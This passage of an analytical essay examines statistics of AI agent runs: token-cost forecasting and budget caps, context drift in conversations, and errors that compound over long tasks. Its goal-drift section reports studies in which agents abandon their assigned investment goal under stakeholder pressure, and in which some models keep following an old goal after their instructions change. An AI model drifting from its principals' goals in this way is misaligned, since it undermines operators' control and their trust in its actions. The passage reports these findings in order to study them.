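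Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast, a method for forecasting an agent's token use, on 11,712 runs with six models. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the median run used 245,000 or 315,000 tokens, depending on the agent software. TokenCast's forecasts of the remaining use during a run were off by 80,000 tokens on average, compared with 115,000 for the next best method. Before the run started, its average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the model's own estimate. Across all models and task sets, TokenCast did slightly worse at the start than the best competing method, so most of its advantage comes from observing the run.

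TokenCast also gives 90% prediction intervals, which contained the actual figure 82% of the time at the start of a run and 91% of the time during it. Ouyang and colleagues switched compaction off in these tests, so the results don't show how accurate TokenCast is when the context suddenly shrinks. In a field it wasn't trained on, its forecasts of remaining use had 47% more error than the model's own estimates, but after training on 20 tasks from that field they had 15% less.

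### Expected cost, caps and bias

A budget holder may want to know the expected cost, the chance that a run exceeds a cap, or whether the forecast is biased. Suppose a task's cost is lognormally distributed, with a median of $1 and Smékal's geometric standard deviation of 1.34. The expected cost is $1.04, because expensive runs lie further from the median than cheap ones. A hundred independent runs would cost about $104, with a standard deviation of about $3. The chance that a single run exceeds a $1.50 cap is 8.3% (own calculation). A task with the same expected cost but more variability would have a different chance of exceeding the cap.

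A run's token count cannot fall, so a run that passes the cap would still be above it at the end if allowed to continue. But the deviation from forecast can cross a limit and come back, which complicates repeated checking, as discussed later.

As the first section explained, deviations average zero only if the forecast equals the expected value. Here the expected value is $1.04, so deviations from a forecast of $0.90 would average +$0.14. Even a good forecast of the median would be 4 cents too low on average. This matters for TokenCast because its final correction minimises the absolute error, which pushes its forecasts towards the median.

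Repeated reading also magnifies bias. In the earlier example, a forecast that is 10% too low underestimates context growth by 100 tokens per call. After 200 calls, the bill exceeds the forecast by 2.0 million tokens on average, which is more than the standard deviation of 1.64 million tokens from chance alone (own calculation).

A forecast of token use can be accurate for a company but wrong for nearly all of its engineers. Agarwal and colleagues found that the JetBrains engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens over five weeks as the one at the 10th, and that the heaviest users were largely the same people throughout. Deviations from the company average cancel across engineers, but most engineers will be persistently above or below it. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Chance differences between runs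 would largely cancel over so much use, so the forecast behind the budget was almost certainly too low.

To test for bias, the budget holder has to compare forecasts with actual costs over many runs. If the standard deviation of costs is 30% of the mean, a 5% bias takes about 144 runs to reach two standard errors, but a 30% bias takes only four (own calculation).

### What a hard cap does to the average

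A hard cap stops a run as soon as it has spent a fixed amount. Only the cheaper runs finish, so their average cost underestimates what the task costs. The table shows this effect for the task with a median cost of $1 (own calculation).

| Cap | Runs stopped | Average cost of finished runs | Average cost of all runs | Total spending per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $1.04 | $1.04 | $1.04 |
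| $2.00 | 0.9% | $1.03 | $1.04 | $1.05 |
| $1.50 | 8.3% | $0.98 | $1.02 | $1.12 |
| $1.20 | 26.7% | $0.90 | $0.98 | $1.33 |

With a cap of $1.20, the finished runs make the task look 14% cheaper than it is, while including the stopped runs raises the cost per finished task by 28%. A budget forecast based only on finished runs will be biased downward, and a cap based on that forecast will stop even more runs.

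The table assumes that every stopped run would have succeeded. If many of them would have failed anyway, a cap saves money. Bai and colleagues found that most models used more tokens on problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about 2 million tokens.

Forecasts can reduce the tokens wasted under a cap by allowing a run to be stopped before it reaches the cap. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven budgets. Stopping runs based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed cap, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay did not measure whether those runs had solved their problems.

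Smékal's experiment shows how a limit on calls can distort a comparison of costs. Smékal first limited runs to 60 calls, which stopped 112 of them. Runs with short task descriptions needed more calls, so the limit stopped them more often. Averaging only the finished runs would have made short descriptions look cheaper than they were. Smékal repeated the stopped runs with a limit of 120 calls, and 108 of the 112 completed successfully.

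## Whether context drift in conversations settles or keeps growing

Context drift is when a model's behaviour moves away from its original instructions during an interaction. For example, a model told to write formally may turn chatty after several requests for a friendlier tone. If drift accumulates like a random walk, long conversations will on average end further from the instructions than short ones, so short tests are a poor guide to long conversations. If something keeps pulling the behaviour back so that drift settles at some level, a test only has to be long enough to reach that level.

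### A random walk and a walk with a restoring force

Let x_t measure how far the behaviour is from the instructions at step t. One equation covers both cases:

x_{t+1} = c + φx_t + ε_{t+1},

where c and φ are constants and the ε are independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². With φ = 1 and c = 0, this is an unbiased random walk. With φ = 1 and any other c, the walk has a systematic drift of c per step. If φ lies between −1 and 1, there is a level m = c/(1 − φ) at which the expected change is zero. Subtracting x_t from both sides gives

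x_{t+1} − x_t = −(1 − φ)(x_t − m) + ε_{t+1}.

On average, each step removes a fraction 1 − φ of the distance from m, which is a restoring force. Old noise therefore fades, and noise from i steps ago has a weight of φ^i. Adding the squared weights gives the variance after t steps from a known start:

Var(x_t) = σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + ... + φ^{2(t−1)}) = σ²(1 − φ^{2t})/(1 − φ²).

The variance approaches σ²/(1 − φ²) when |φ| < 1. When φ = 1, every term in the sum is 1, so the variance is σ²t, as before. The table compares three values of φ for runs that start at the level, with σ = 1 (own calculation).

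| φ | Steps for a deviation to halve | Standard deviation after 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | Standard deviation of the time average, 100 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | never | 10 | 100 | 5.8 | 58 |

After 10,000 steps, the random walk has spread 14 times as far as the process with φ = 0.99. The time average of the φ = 0.99 process is also converging, so that process is ergodic in the mean. After 100 steps, however, the two processes are still similar in both their spread and the behavior of their time averages.

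A single record of 100 steps is too short to distinguish drift that settles slowly (φ = 0.99) from drift that keeps growing (φ = 1). At φ = 0.99 and a typical distance of 7 from the level, the restoring force is 0.07 per step, while the noise is 1. The usual way to look for this force is to fit a straight line to each step's change against the current value. The line's slope estimates φ − 1. Dufour (2008) explains that one can test φ = 1 with either the slope multiplied by the number of observations or the slope's t-value, which is the slope divided by its standard error. Both tests need special tables.

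According to the tables that Wuertz reproduces in software, the estimated slope for a pure random walk of 100 steps falls between about −0.137 and −0.001 in 90% of cases. The true slope at φ = 0.99 is −0.01, well inside that range. A slope of −0.01 would not reach the 5% critical value until the record had about 1,400 steps (own calculation).

### Eight turns, with and without reminders

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that context drift settles at a level. They measured how far a model's predictions differ from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for behaviour consistent with the user's goal. At each turn, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence

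D_t = Σ q_t(y) log(q_t(y)/p_t(y)),

where q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to the token y and p_t(y) is GPT-4.1's probability for the same token. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, all of them open-weight models from 2024 with many newer successors.

In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. From the second turn on, the user made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with these rules, such as asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The other task used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. The tested models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and another model, o1,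 rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and profile.

The divergence did not keep rising in either task. In the rewriting task, its running average settled near 15.0 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. In τ-bench, the averages for the three models were between 5.8 and 6.9 and changed little from early to late turns. Dongre and colleagues then repeated the τ-bench conversations with reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. The reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the average rating from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. In some cases the divergence rose again after a reminder.

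Dongre and colleagues conclude that context drift is bounded and controllable. To support this, they fitted the line

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t

and interpreted a negative slope b as a restoring force towards the level −a/b. The table gives their fits, which include GPT-4.1 compared with itself but not Qwen2 7B. R² is the share of the variance in the changes that the line accounts for, and the rank correlation is between the current value and the change that follows. The values of φ and t are own calculations.

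| Model | Reminders | Slope b | φ = 1 + b | R² | Rank correlation | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 0.04 | 0.494 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.626 | −0.89 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.049 | −0.05 | 0.494 | −0.75 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 0.278 | −0.54 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.432 | −0.43 | 0.723 | −0.89 | −3.6 |
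| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 0.538 | −0.82 | −2.4 |

Not all the fitted levels move as the paper describes. With reminders, the level falls from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rises from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper also describes the rank correlations as below −0.7, but only four of the six are.

### Why a negative slope is weak evidence

Economists call this fit the Dickey–Fuller regression and use it to test whether a series is a random walk. Its slope tends to be negative even for a pure random walk. Within any finite record, the highest value can only be followed by a fall and the lowest by a rise, so the walk appears to return towards the middle. In Wuertz's tables for 25 observations, the slope is negative for about 95% of random walks. If that figure held for shorter records, six independent walks would all give negative slopes about three times in four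 (own calculation).

The slope therefore has to be more negative than a random walk would usually produce. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, simulated many random walks and summarised the results in a formula. For a regression with a constant and T observations, the 5% critical value of t is

−2.86154 − 2.8903/T − 4.234/T² − 40.040/T³.

The formula gives −3.02 for 20 observations. Eight turns provide only seven changes, for which it gives −3.48. That value is approximate because MacKinnon's simulations started at 20 observations. The six published rank correlations confirm that there are seven points. Each equals 1 − k/56 for some even number k, as a rank correlation must with seven points and no ties (own calculation).

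With seven points and a negative slope, the t-value follows from R² as t = −√(5R²/(1 − R²)), which gives values between −1.4 and −3.6. Only Llama 3.1 8B without reminders passes the critical value. If all six series were independent random walks, at least one would pass by chance about 26% of the time. Five of the six would seem significant against the ordinary one-sided t-table, where the threshold is −2.02 (own calculation).

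Dongre and colleagues also resampled their conversations and found that the 95% intervals for the slopes were entirely below zero. These intervals show how much the slopes depend on which conversations were sampled, but resampling does not correct for the tendency of a random walk to produce negative slopes too.

Failing the test is not evidence of a random walk either. If each turn's divergence is independent noise about a fixed level (φ = 0), the expected slope in a long record is −1 and R² is one half, because half of the variance in the change x_{t+1} − x_t comes from x_t. The fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders match these values almost exactly. But with seven points, an R² of one half gives a t-value of only −2.2, so the test would usually miss even a process that returned to its level at every turn. A typical t-value would reach the critical value with about 12 changes,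 and the test would detect such a process reliably with about 25 (own calculation).

Slopes near −1 would mean that a turn's divergence does not depend on the previous turn's. That is plausible, since D_t compares two sets of predictions at each turn and does not add up earlier differences. Divergence would then not return gradually to a level, because nothing would carry over. In the linear model, the effect of one reminder is multiplied by φ each turn, so with φ near zero it would be gone by the next turn. Any lasting benefit would have to come from a change in the level itself, perhaps because the reminder stays in the context.

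A slope can also be too negative. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, φ is −1.44. Taken literally, this fit means that a deviation from the level would become 1.44 times as large on the opposite side at the next turn, so the swings would keep growing. For such a process to stay bounded, the slope must lie between −2 and 0.

GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be close to zero, and in one place the paper gives it as below 0.05 over ten turns. Yet the fitted level without reminders is 1.8, and one point lies 5.8 away from the fitted line. Some of the variation in D_t may therefore come from the measurement.

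Dongre and colleagues support their interpretation with a bound on the distance from the level D*:

|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ)/(1 − λ),

where ε is the largest possible noise, δ is the average strength of the reminders and λ is between 0 and 1. Requiring λ to be below 1 assumes the restoring force from the start. If the reminders are stronger than the noise, the right-hand side also eventually becomes negative, which a distance cannot be. The bound therefore cannot hold as written in the case where reminders are supposed to work best.

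Even if the average stayed flat over many more turns, that would not show whether individual conversations settle, because the average of many unbiased random walks also stays flat while the individual walks spread apart. The way to find out is to measure whether the spread between conversations grows from turn to turn.

### A loss without systematic drift

Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards*, take the opposite view of agents that get no feedback. Their paper is about agents that answer questions by filtering and sorting tables, and an appendix contains a proposition about how errors develop. Let Y_S be the agent's loss after S steps, a number that is zero if the answer is right and positive if it is wrong. They assume that a further step adds randomness but no correction:

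E[Y_S | Y_{S−1}] = Y_{S−1}.

A process with this property is a martingale. The unbiased random walk is one example, but the steps of a martingale may also depend on its current value. By the law of total variance,

Var(Y_S) = Var(Y_{S−1}) + E[Var(Y_S | Y_{S−1})],

and since the last term cannot be negative, the variance never falls. Kwok and colleagues use this to explain why agents need feedback at every step.

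The proof is correct, but its assumption does not suit a loss. Under that assumption, a loss that starts at zero has an expected value of zero at every later step. Because a loss is never negative, it must then stay at zero, so an agent that starts without error could never make an error. The same applies from any later point at which the loss reaches zero. The assumption therefore rules out the paper's own example, in which an agent has the right answer after three steps and abandons it at the fourth, when it starts using the opponents' scores.

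If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, it can never change in an unbiased walk. After a wrong answer, the expected loss at the next step must also be 1, and because 1 is the maximum, the next answer must be wrong too. The variance therefore stays constant.

If the loss has no upper limit, its variance can grow without agents getting worse. Suppose the loss starts at 1 and at each step either doubles or drops to zero, with equal probability. After 10 steps, 1,023 out of 1,024 runs on average have no loss, and the remaining one has a loss of 1,024. The variance has risen from 0 to 1,023, but the mean is still 1 (own calculation).

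The martingale assumption works better for a signed error, such as the error in a stock record. If that error is an unbiased random walk, its absolute size still rises on average, so the loss has a positive systematic drift even though the error has none. Kwok and colleagues found that feedback on the state of the table raised accuracy by an average of 26.7 percentage points. This result supports using feedback, but it does not test the martingale assumption.

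### Agents under pressure to change goals

Both the fitted lines and the martingale describe a process without outside pressure. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) instead gave agents a reason to depart from their instructions. The agent managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions, and each step was one quarter of trading. In one setting, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails favouring the other goal over 30 steps, but was never ordered to change. In another, it first had to pursue the other goal temporarily and then return to its own for 10 steps. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per setting.

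The main score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the same share under pressure. When the goal was profit and was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. When the goal concerned emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Explicitly instructing the agent to ignore all other goals reduced the scores significantly.

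Context drift was greater the longer a model had pursued a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini was already strongly affected after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested in the wrong shares in 240 runs, though after 64 steps it occasionally failed to sell some it already held.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the context caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token of the same total length, the scores were mostly much lower. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text, the scores rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models imitate earlier replies, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. If the tendency to imitate does increase with the number of replies, it is a systematic effect rather than an accumulation of random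 errors.

The scoring method makes it hard to see how context drift develops within a run. The score at each step covers all investments so far, so a sudden change looks gradual. If an agent with equal quarterly budgets follows its goal for 10 quarters and then invests everything in the wrong shares, its score is 0.33 after 15 quarters and 0.67 after 30. The method also sets negative differences to zero before averaging over seeds, so normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 would give an average score of about 0.04 (own calculation).

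In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step, so an agent's score could return to zero. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero.

They then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 steps, when its portfolio had already moved away from the goal. This directly tests for a restoring force, because the process starts far from its level. If φ were 0.9, about 35% of the deviation would remain after 10 steps, compared with 90% for φ = 0.99 and all of it for a random walk (own calculation). Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to zero. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally moved further from the goal.

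An agent may also have more than one level at which its drift settles. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed their instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. The models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. If half of an agent's runs follow each goal, the average score is 0.5, which describes none of the runs. As with the operator who tosses a coin before each run, a single run may settle at a level other than the ensemble average.

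A restoring force can also pull a model away from its instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. Context drift would then be bounded, but a longer conversation would bring the model closer to the wrong behaviour.

### Records of longer conversations

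Studies of other measures disagree about whether context drift keeps growing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites experiments in which models followed instructions less and less as conversations got longer; in one, the decline was significant within eight rounds. *AMEL* (2026) placed 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, mostly "yes" or mostly "no", before a new question and found that the resulting bias was about the same for every length. If each judgment had added the same amount of bias, the bias would have been ten times as large after 50 judgments as after 5.

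These results could all come from the same kind of process. With a restoring force, a model that starts with zero drift covers, on average, a fraction 1 − φ^t of the distance to its long-run level in t turns. With φ = 0.9, that is 57% after 8 turns and more than 99% after 50, so an eight-turn study would find a steady decline in compliance. With φ = 0.5, it is 97% after 5 turns, so a study that starts at turn 5 would find almost no further change (own calculation).

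Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity along a direction associated with its usual role as an assistant. The measure often fell during conversations about therapy and philosophy but generally remained stable in those about coding. In some writing tasks, it started low and then rose. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared answers with exact solutions at every turn for 100 turns. A record of that length can distinguish a random walk from independent noise, but not from a process with φ = 0.99.

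In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected much longer records, from 57 real working sessions with coding agents that ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. The session they studied most closely had 9,643 agent steps. At several points in each session, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the session. The answers were used to measure changes in how a model talks about itself. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences might name Python when asked for its favourite programming language. This kind of change is narrower than a departure from the model's instructions.

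Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 means fully in the usual style of an assistant. Ding and colleagues subtracted the score after the real session from the score after meaningless text of the same length. In the closely studied session, this gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. Across all 57 sessions, the gap had already appeared a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. In a later test of newer models, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

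The size of the gap depends heavily on which judge scores the sessions. The main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but five judges disagreed even on whether the gap was positive or negative. The ranking of the models varied less from judge to judge.

Context compaction made little difference, changing the gap by an average of −0.03 over 169 compactions. A reminder of about 78 tokens brought most models back almost to the top of the scale. But the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, and some of the questions were about preferences, so a high score afterwards is not surprising. Repeating the instructions worked as well on these questions.

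The early start and slight decline are evidence against a constant systematic drift. They do not rule out an unbiased random walk, which would leave the average gap unchanged. If the gap in each session followed such a walk from the start, its standard deviation across sessions would be about 3.2 times as large at the end of the session as after the first tenth (own calculation). Ding and colleagues have released the individual scores, so others can check this after allowing for scoring noise.

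Another limitation is that all 23 models in the comparison read the same transcript, which a Claude model had produced. Their own answers never became part of the later context, so a change in one answer could not lead to further changes. Ding and colleagues note that they have not tested how each model's behaviour develops in a session of its own.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports an accelerating decline rather than a stable level or a random walk. All of the paper's data, including its 847 workflows, are simulated. An index of stable behaviour first fell noticeably after a median of 73 interactions. It lost 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath suggests that context drift reinforces itself, as it would if errors raised the chance of further errors. The simulation shows what such a process could look like, but it is not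 evidence that real agents behave this way.

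## Errors that build on earlier errors in long tasks

The steps of an unbiased random walk are independent and average zero. An agent's errors in a long task could easily violate both conditions. They do not average zero if the agent makes the same mistake in every run, and they are not independent if one mistake leads to the next. Several research groups have studied this by running agents repeatedly on the same tasks.

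### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which now have successors. The tests included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four answer options, and SWE-bench Verified, the coding problems from the section on token bills. For the coding problems, they recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed. They collected at least 30 answers or runs per question.

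Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models also reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at their median length. Variance still made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, with nearly the same accuracy.

If the agent passes a single unit test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance makes up a share p of the error. The variance is 0.09 both for a test that the agent passes in 27 of 30 runs and for one that it passes in 3 of 30, but it makes up 90% of the error on the first test and 10% on the second (own calculation). A rising share therefore means that more of the failures occur on tests that the agent often passes, even if the variance itself isn't rising.

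In a third experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The share of error due to variance rose over the 2,048 steps of each run, although in the smaller models it levelled off once they lost the right path and got stuck. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the variance came from the 4,096 different starting points and not from random sampling.

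### What the rising share says about the walk

In the study by Hägele and colleagues, runs of the same task end in different places, as the walk model predicts, but the study does not show that the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. The variance of a pass-or-fail result can never exceed 0.25, so it cannot keep growing with every step. Most of the comparisons are also between different questions, not between earlier and later points of one run. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance usually accumulates unless something corrects it, but they did not test this mechanism.

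The results do count against a walk with a constant systematic drift. If the error changes by μ per step on average, the squared bias is μ²T² and the variance is σ²T, so variance makes up σ²/(σ² + μ²T) of their sum. This share falls as the run gets longer. If μ is a tenth of σ, the share falls from 50% after 100 steps to 9% after 1,000. If the bias instead stays fixed at 10σ, the share rises from 50% to 91% over the same steps (own calculation). The measured shares look more like the fixed bias, as far as test scores can be compared with an unbounded walk.

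Mistakes may also lengthen runs, because an agent that goes wrong needs extra steps to recover. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So raising the reasoning budget did not have the same effect as a model happening to reason longer.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that pairs of runs of the same task first differed within the first 1% of their tokens. This happened even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output repeatable. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5 with normal settings and at token 56 with temperature 0. The researchers expect longer runs to end further apart, but they did not measure this.

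### One step off the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examines dependence between steps using data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty explains the difference.

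For each task, Lee defined the usual solution path as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs, regardless of order. When judging a run, Lee built this set without successful runs by models of the same family. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the set combined. Adherence was 0.060 higher on average in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task.

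After an agent called a tool outside the set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the set too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. Lee estimated this from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, adjusting for differences between runs in the average rate of such calls.

The 22.7 points measure persistence, meaning how strongly one step depends on the last. Lee calls them the drift coefficient and describes the agent's search as having a random-walk component, but drift is the average change per step, and the increments of a random walk do not depend on earlier increments. After a call outside the path, the agent usually returns on the next call. If the probability of leaving the path after a call on it is 18.1%, the probability of staying off after a call outside it is 40.8%, so the next call is back on the path 59% of the time and the average detour lasts 1.7 calls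 (own calculation).

This average probably combines runs that make short detours with runs that never recover. Lee gives an example of a failed run that leaves the path at its sixth call and makes 32 more calls outside it. If every detour had a 40.8% chance of continuing at each call, fewer than one in a trillion would last that long (own calculation).

Persistence does not necessarily mean that earlier errors cause later ones. An agent may sensibly call an unusual tool five times in a row because it needs the tool to read five web pages. It is also unclear how much the difference in adherence contributes to failure. The difference was not statistically significant halfway through the runs and became large only at the end. In Lee's example, the usual path includes writing a file, which the failed run never did, so failing lowered its adherence. Lee acknowledges that ruling out other explanations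 would require an experiment.

### How correlation changes the variance

Suppose that neighbouring increments have correlation r and that the correlation shrinks by a factor of r with each further step. Increments k steps apart then have covariance σ²r^k, and a run of T steps contains T − k such pairs. The cross terms that vanished for independent increments now remain:

Var(S_T) = σ²[T + 2((T − 1)r + (T − 2)r² + ... + r^(T−1))].

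For a long run, nearly every increment has its full set of neighbours, so dividing by σ²T gives approximately

1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + ...) = 1 + 2r/(1 − r) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

With r = 0.227, the variance is about 1.6 times that of independent increments, and the standard deviation is 26% larger. With r = 0.9, the variance is 19 times that of independent increments. The value 0.227 is only an illustration. It is not a conversion of Lee's estimate, which concerns whether a tool belongs to a set rather than the size and direction of an error.

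In both cases, the variance still grows in proportion to T once the run is long enough, but in short runs it can appear to grow faster. With r = 0.9, going from 10 to 20 steps triples the variance, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps only doubles it (own calculation). Toolathlon tasks take about 20 calls, which is too short to tell strong but fading correlation apart from errors that keep reinforcing themselves.

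The variance grows faster than T if the correlation does not fade. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, assume in an appendix that every pair of steps has the same correlation, however far apart. For such a correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

σ²T(1 + (T − 1)ρ),

which eventually grows with T². This is the same as giving each run its own fixed tendency to err, like the coin toss between two configurations in the first section. A correlation of 0.01 that never fades produces more variance than one of 0.9 that fades, once the run exceeds about 1,800 steps (own calculation).

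Errors can also feed on the accumulated error itself. If each step adds a fraction a of the current total, then

S_{t+1} = (1 + a)S_t + X_{t+1},

which is the opposite of a restoring force. The variance is σ²((1 + a)^(2T) − 1)/((1 + a)² − 1), so it grows exponentially. The table gives the standard deviation of the total for σ = 1 (own calculation).

| Dependence between steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
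|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Fading, r = 0.227 | 5.6 | 13 | 40 |
| Fading, r = 0.9 | 15 | 41 | 137 |
| Constant, ρ = 0.01 | 4.9 | 14 | 105 |
| Each step adds 1% of the current error | 4.9 | 18 | 148,000 |

After 20 steps, the values in the last two rows are almost the same as under independence, so a test on short tasks would miss the kinds of dependence that matter most in long ones.

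### Evidence that errors cause further errors

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put errors into the context themselves, because task difficulty then can't explain the later errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of injected errors in its earlier turns rose. The paper separates this effect from the general loss of accuracy in long contexts. Larger models showed less of that general loss, but they were no less affected by the injected errors.

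Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on GPQA questions with wrong answers already in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong answers matched one already there. A model choosing at random among a question's three wrong options would match a third of the time with one wrong answer in the context, and two thirds of the time with two different ones (own calculation). The wrong answers in the context were chosen at random, so the models were not just returning to errors they would have made anyway.

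Noticing an error does not always remove its influence. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle and looked only at cases where the model correctly judged the draft to be wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than without a draft.

These experiments support self-reinforcement, but they don't show that the total error grows exponentially over a real task. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, compared the task state inferred from an agent's log with the true state at each step. In simulated customer service, errors were more clustered than independent errors would be. Longer tasks allowed larger clusters, but the gap between the inferred and true states remained bounded. This may be partly because a finite task contains a limited number of facts to get wrong.

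Song and Cai also looked for correlation over long distances and report support for it in a task of searching several documents, but only partial support in a controlled puzzle. If correlation fades slowly enough, the sum of correlations that replaces r + r² + r³ + ... is infinite, and the variance grows faster than T even without self-reinforcement. For example, if the correlation at distance k falls in proportion to 1/√k, the variance grows in proportion to T^1.5 (own calculation).

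### Failures that end the run

A mistake can also be final, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. The walk then stops, so later steps can neither offset the error nor add to it. The usual model for this case assumes that each of N steps independently has probability p of being correct, so the probability of a flawless run is p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that with p = 0.99, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats the formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from some errors and errors may depend on each other.

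It also describes a model with an intermediate state. An error first contaminates the agent's work, and the agent then either recovers or fails for good. Let q be the probability per step of contamination, r the probability of recovery and b the probability of final failure, the last two applying only while the work is contaminated. The average number of steps before final failure is then

(r + b)/(qb) + 1/b.

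With q = 0.01 and b = 0.05, an agent that never recovers lasts 120 steps on average. With r = 0.05 it lasts 220, and with r = 0.45 it lasts 1,020 (own calculation). Better recovery can therefore make an agent last much longer, even if it makes mistakes just as often. But agents do not seem to recover well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often did not recover after the first one.

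*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar figures for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. When the first error came early, only 2.9% of episodes in one set and 5.6% in another succeeded. Early errors are probably more common in hard episodes, so they may not have caused all of these failures. Song and Cai found that agents in ALFWorld could recover from false beliefs about the state of the task, but an agent may correct its beliefs and still run out of steps.

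*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with runs going either well or very badly.

### A measure of variance that mostly follows the pass rate

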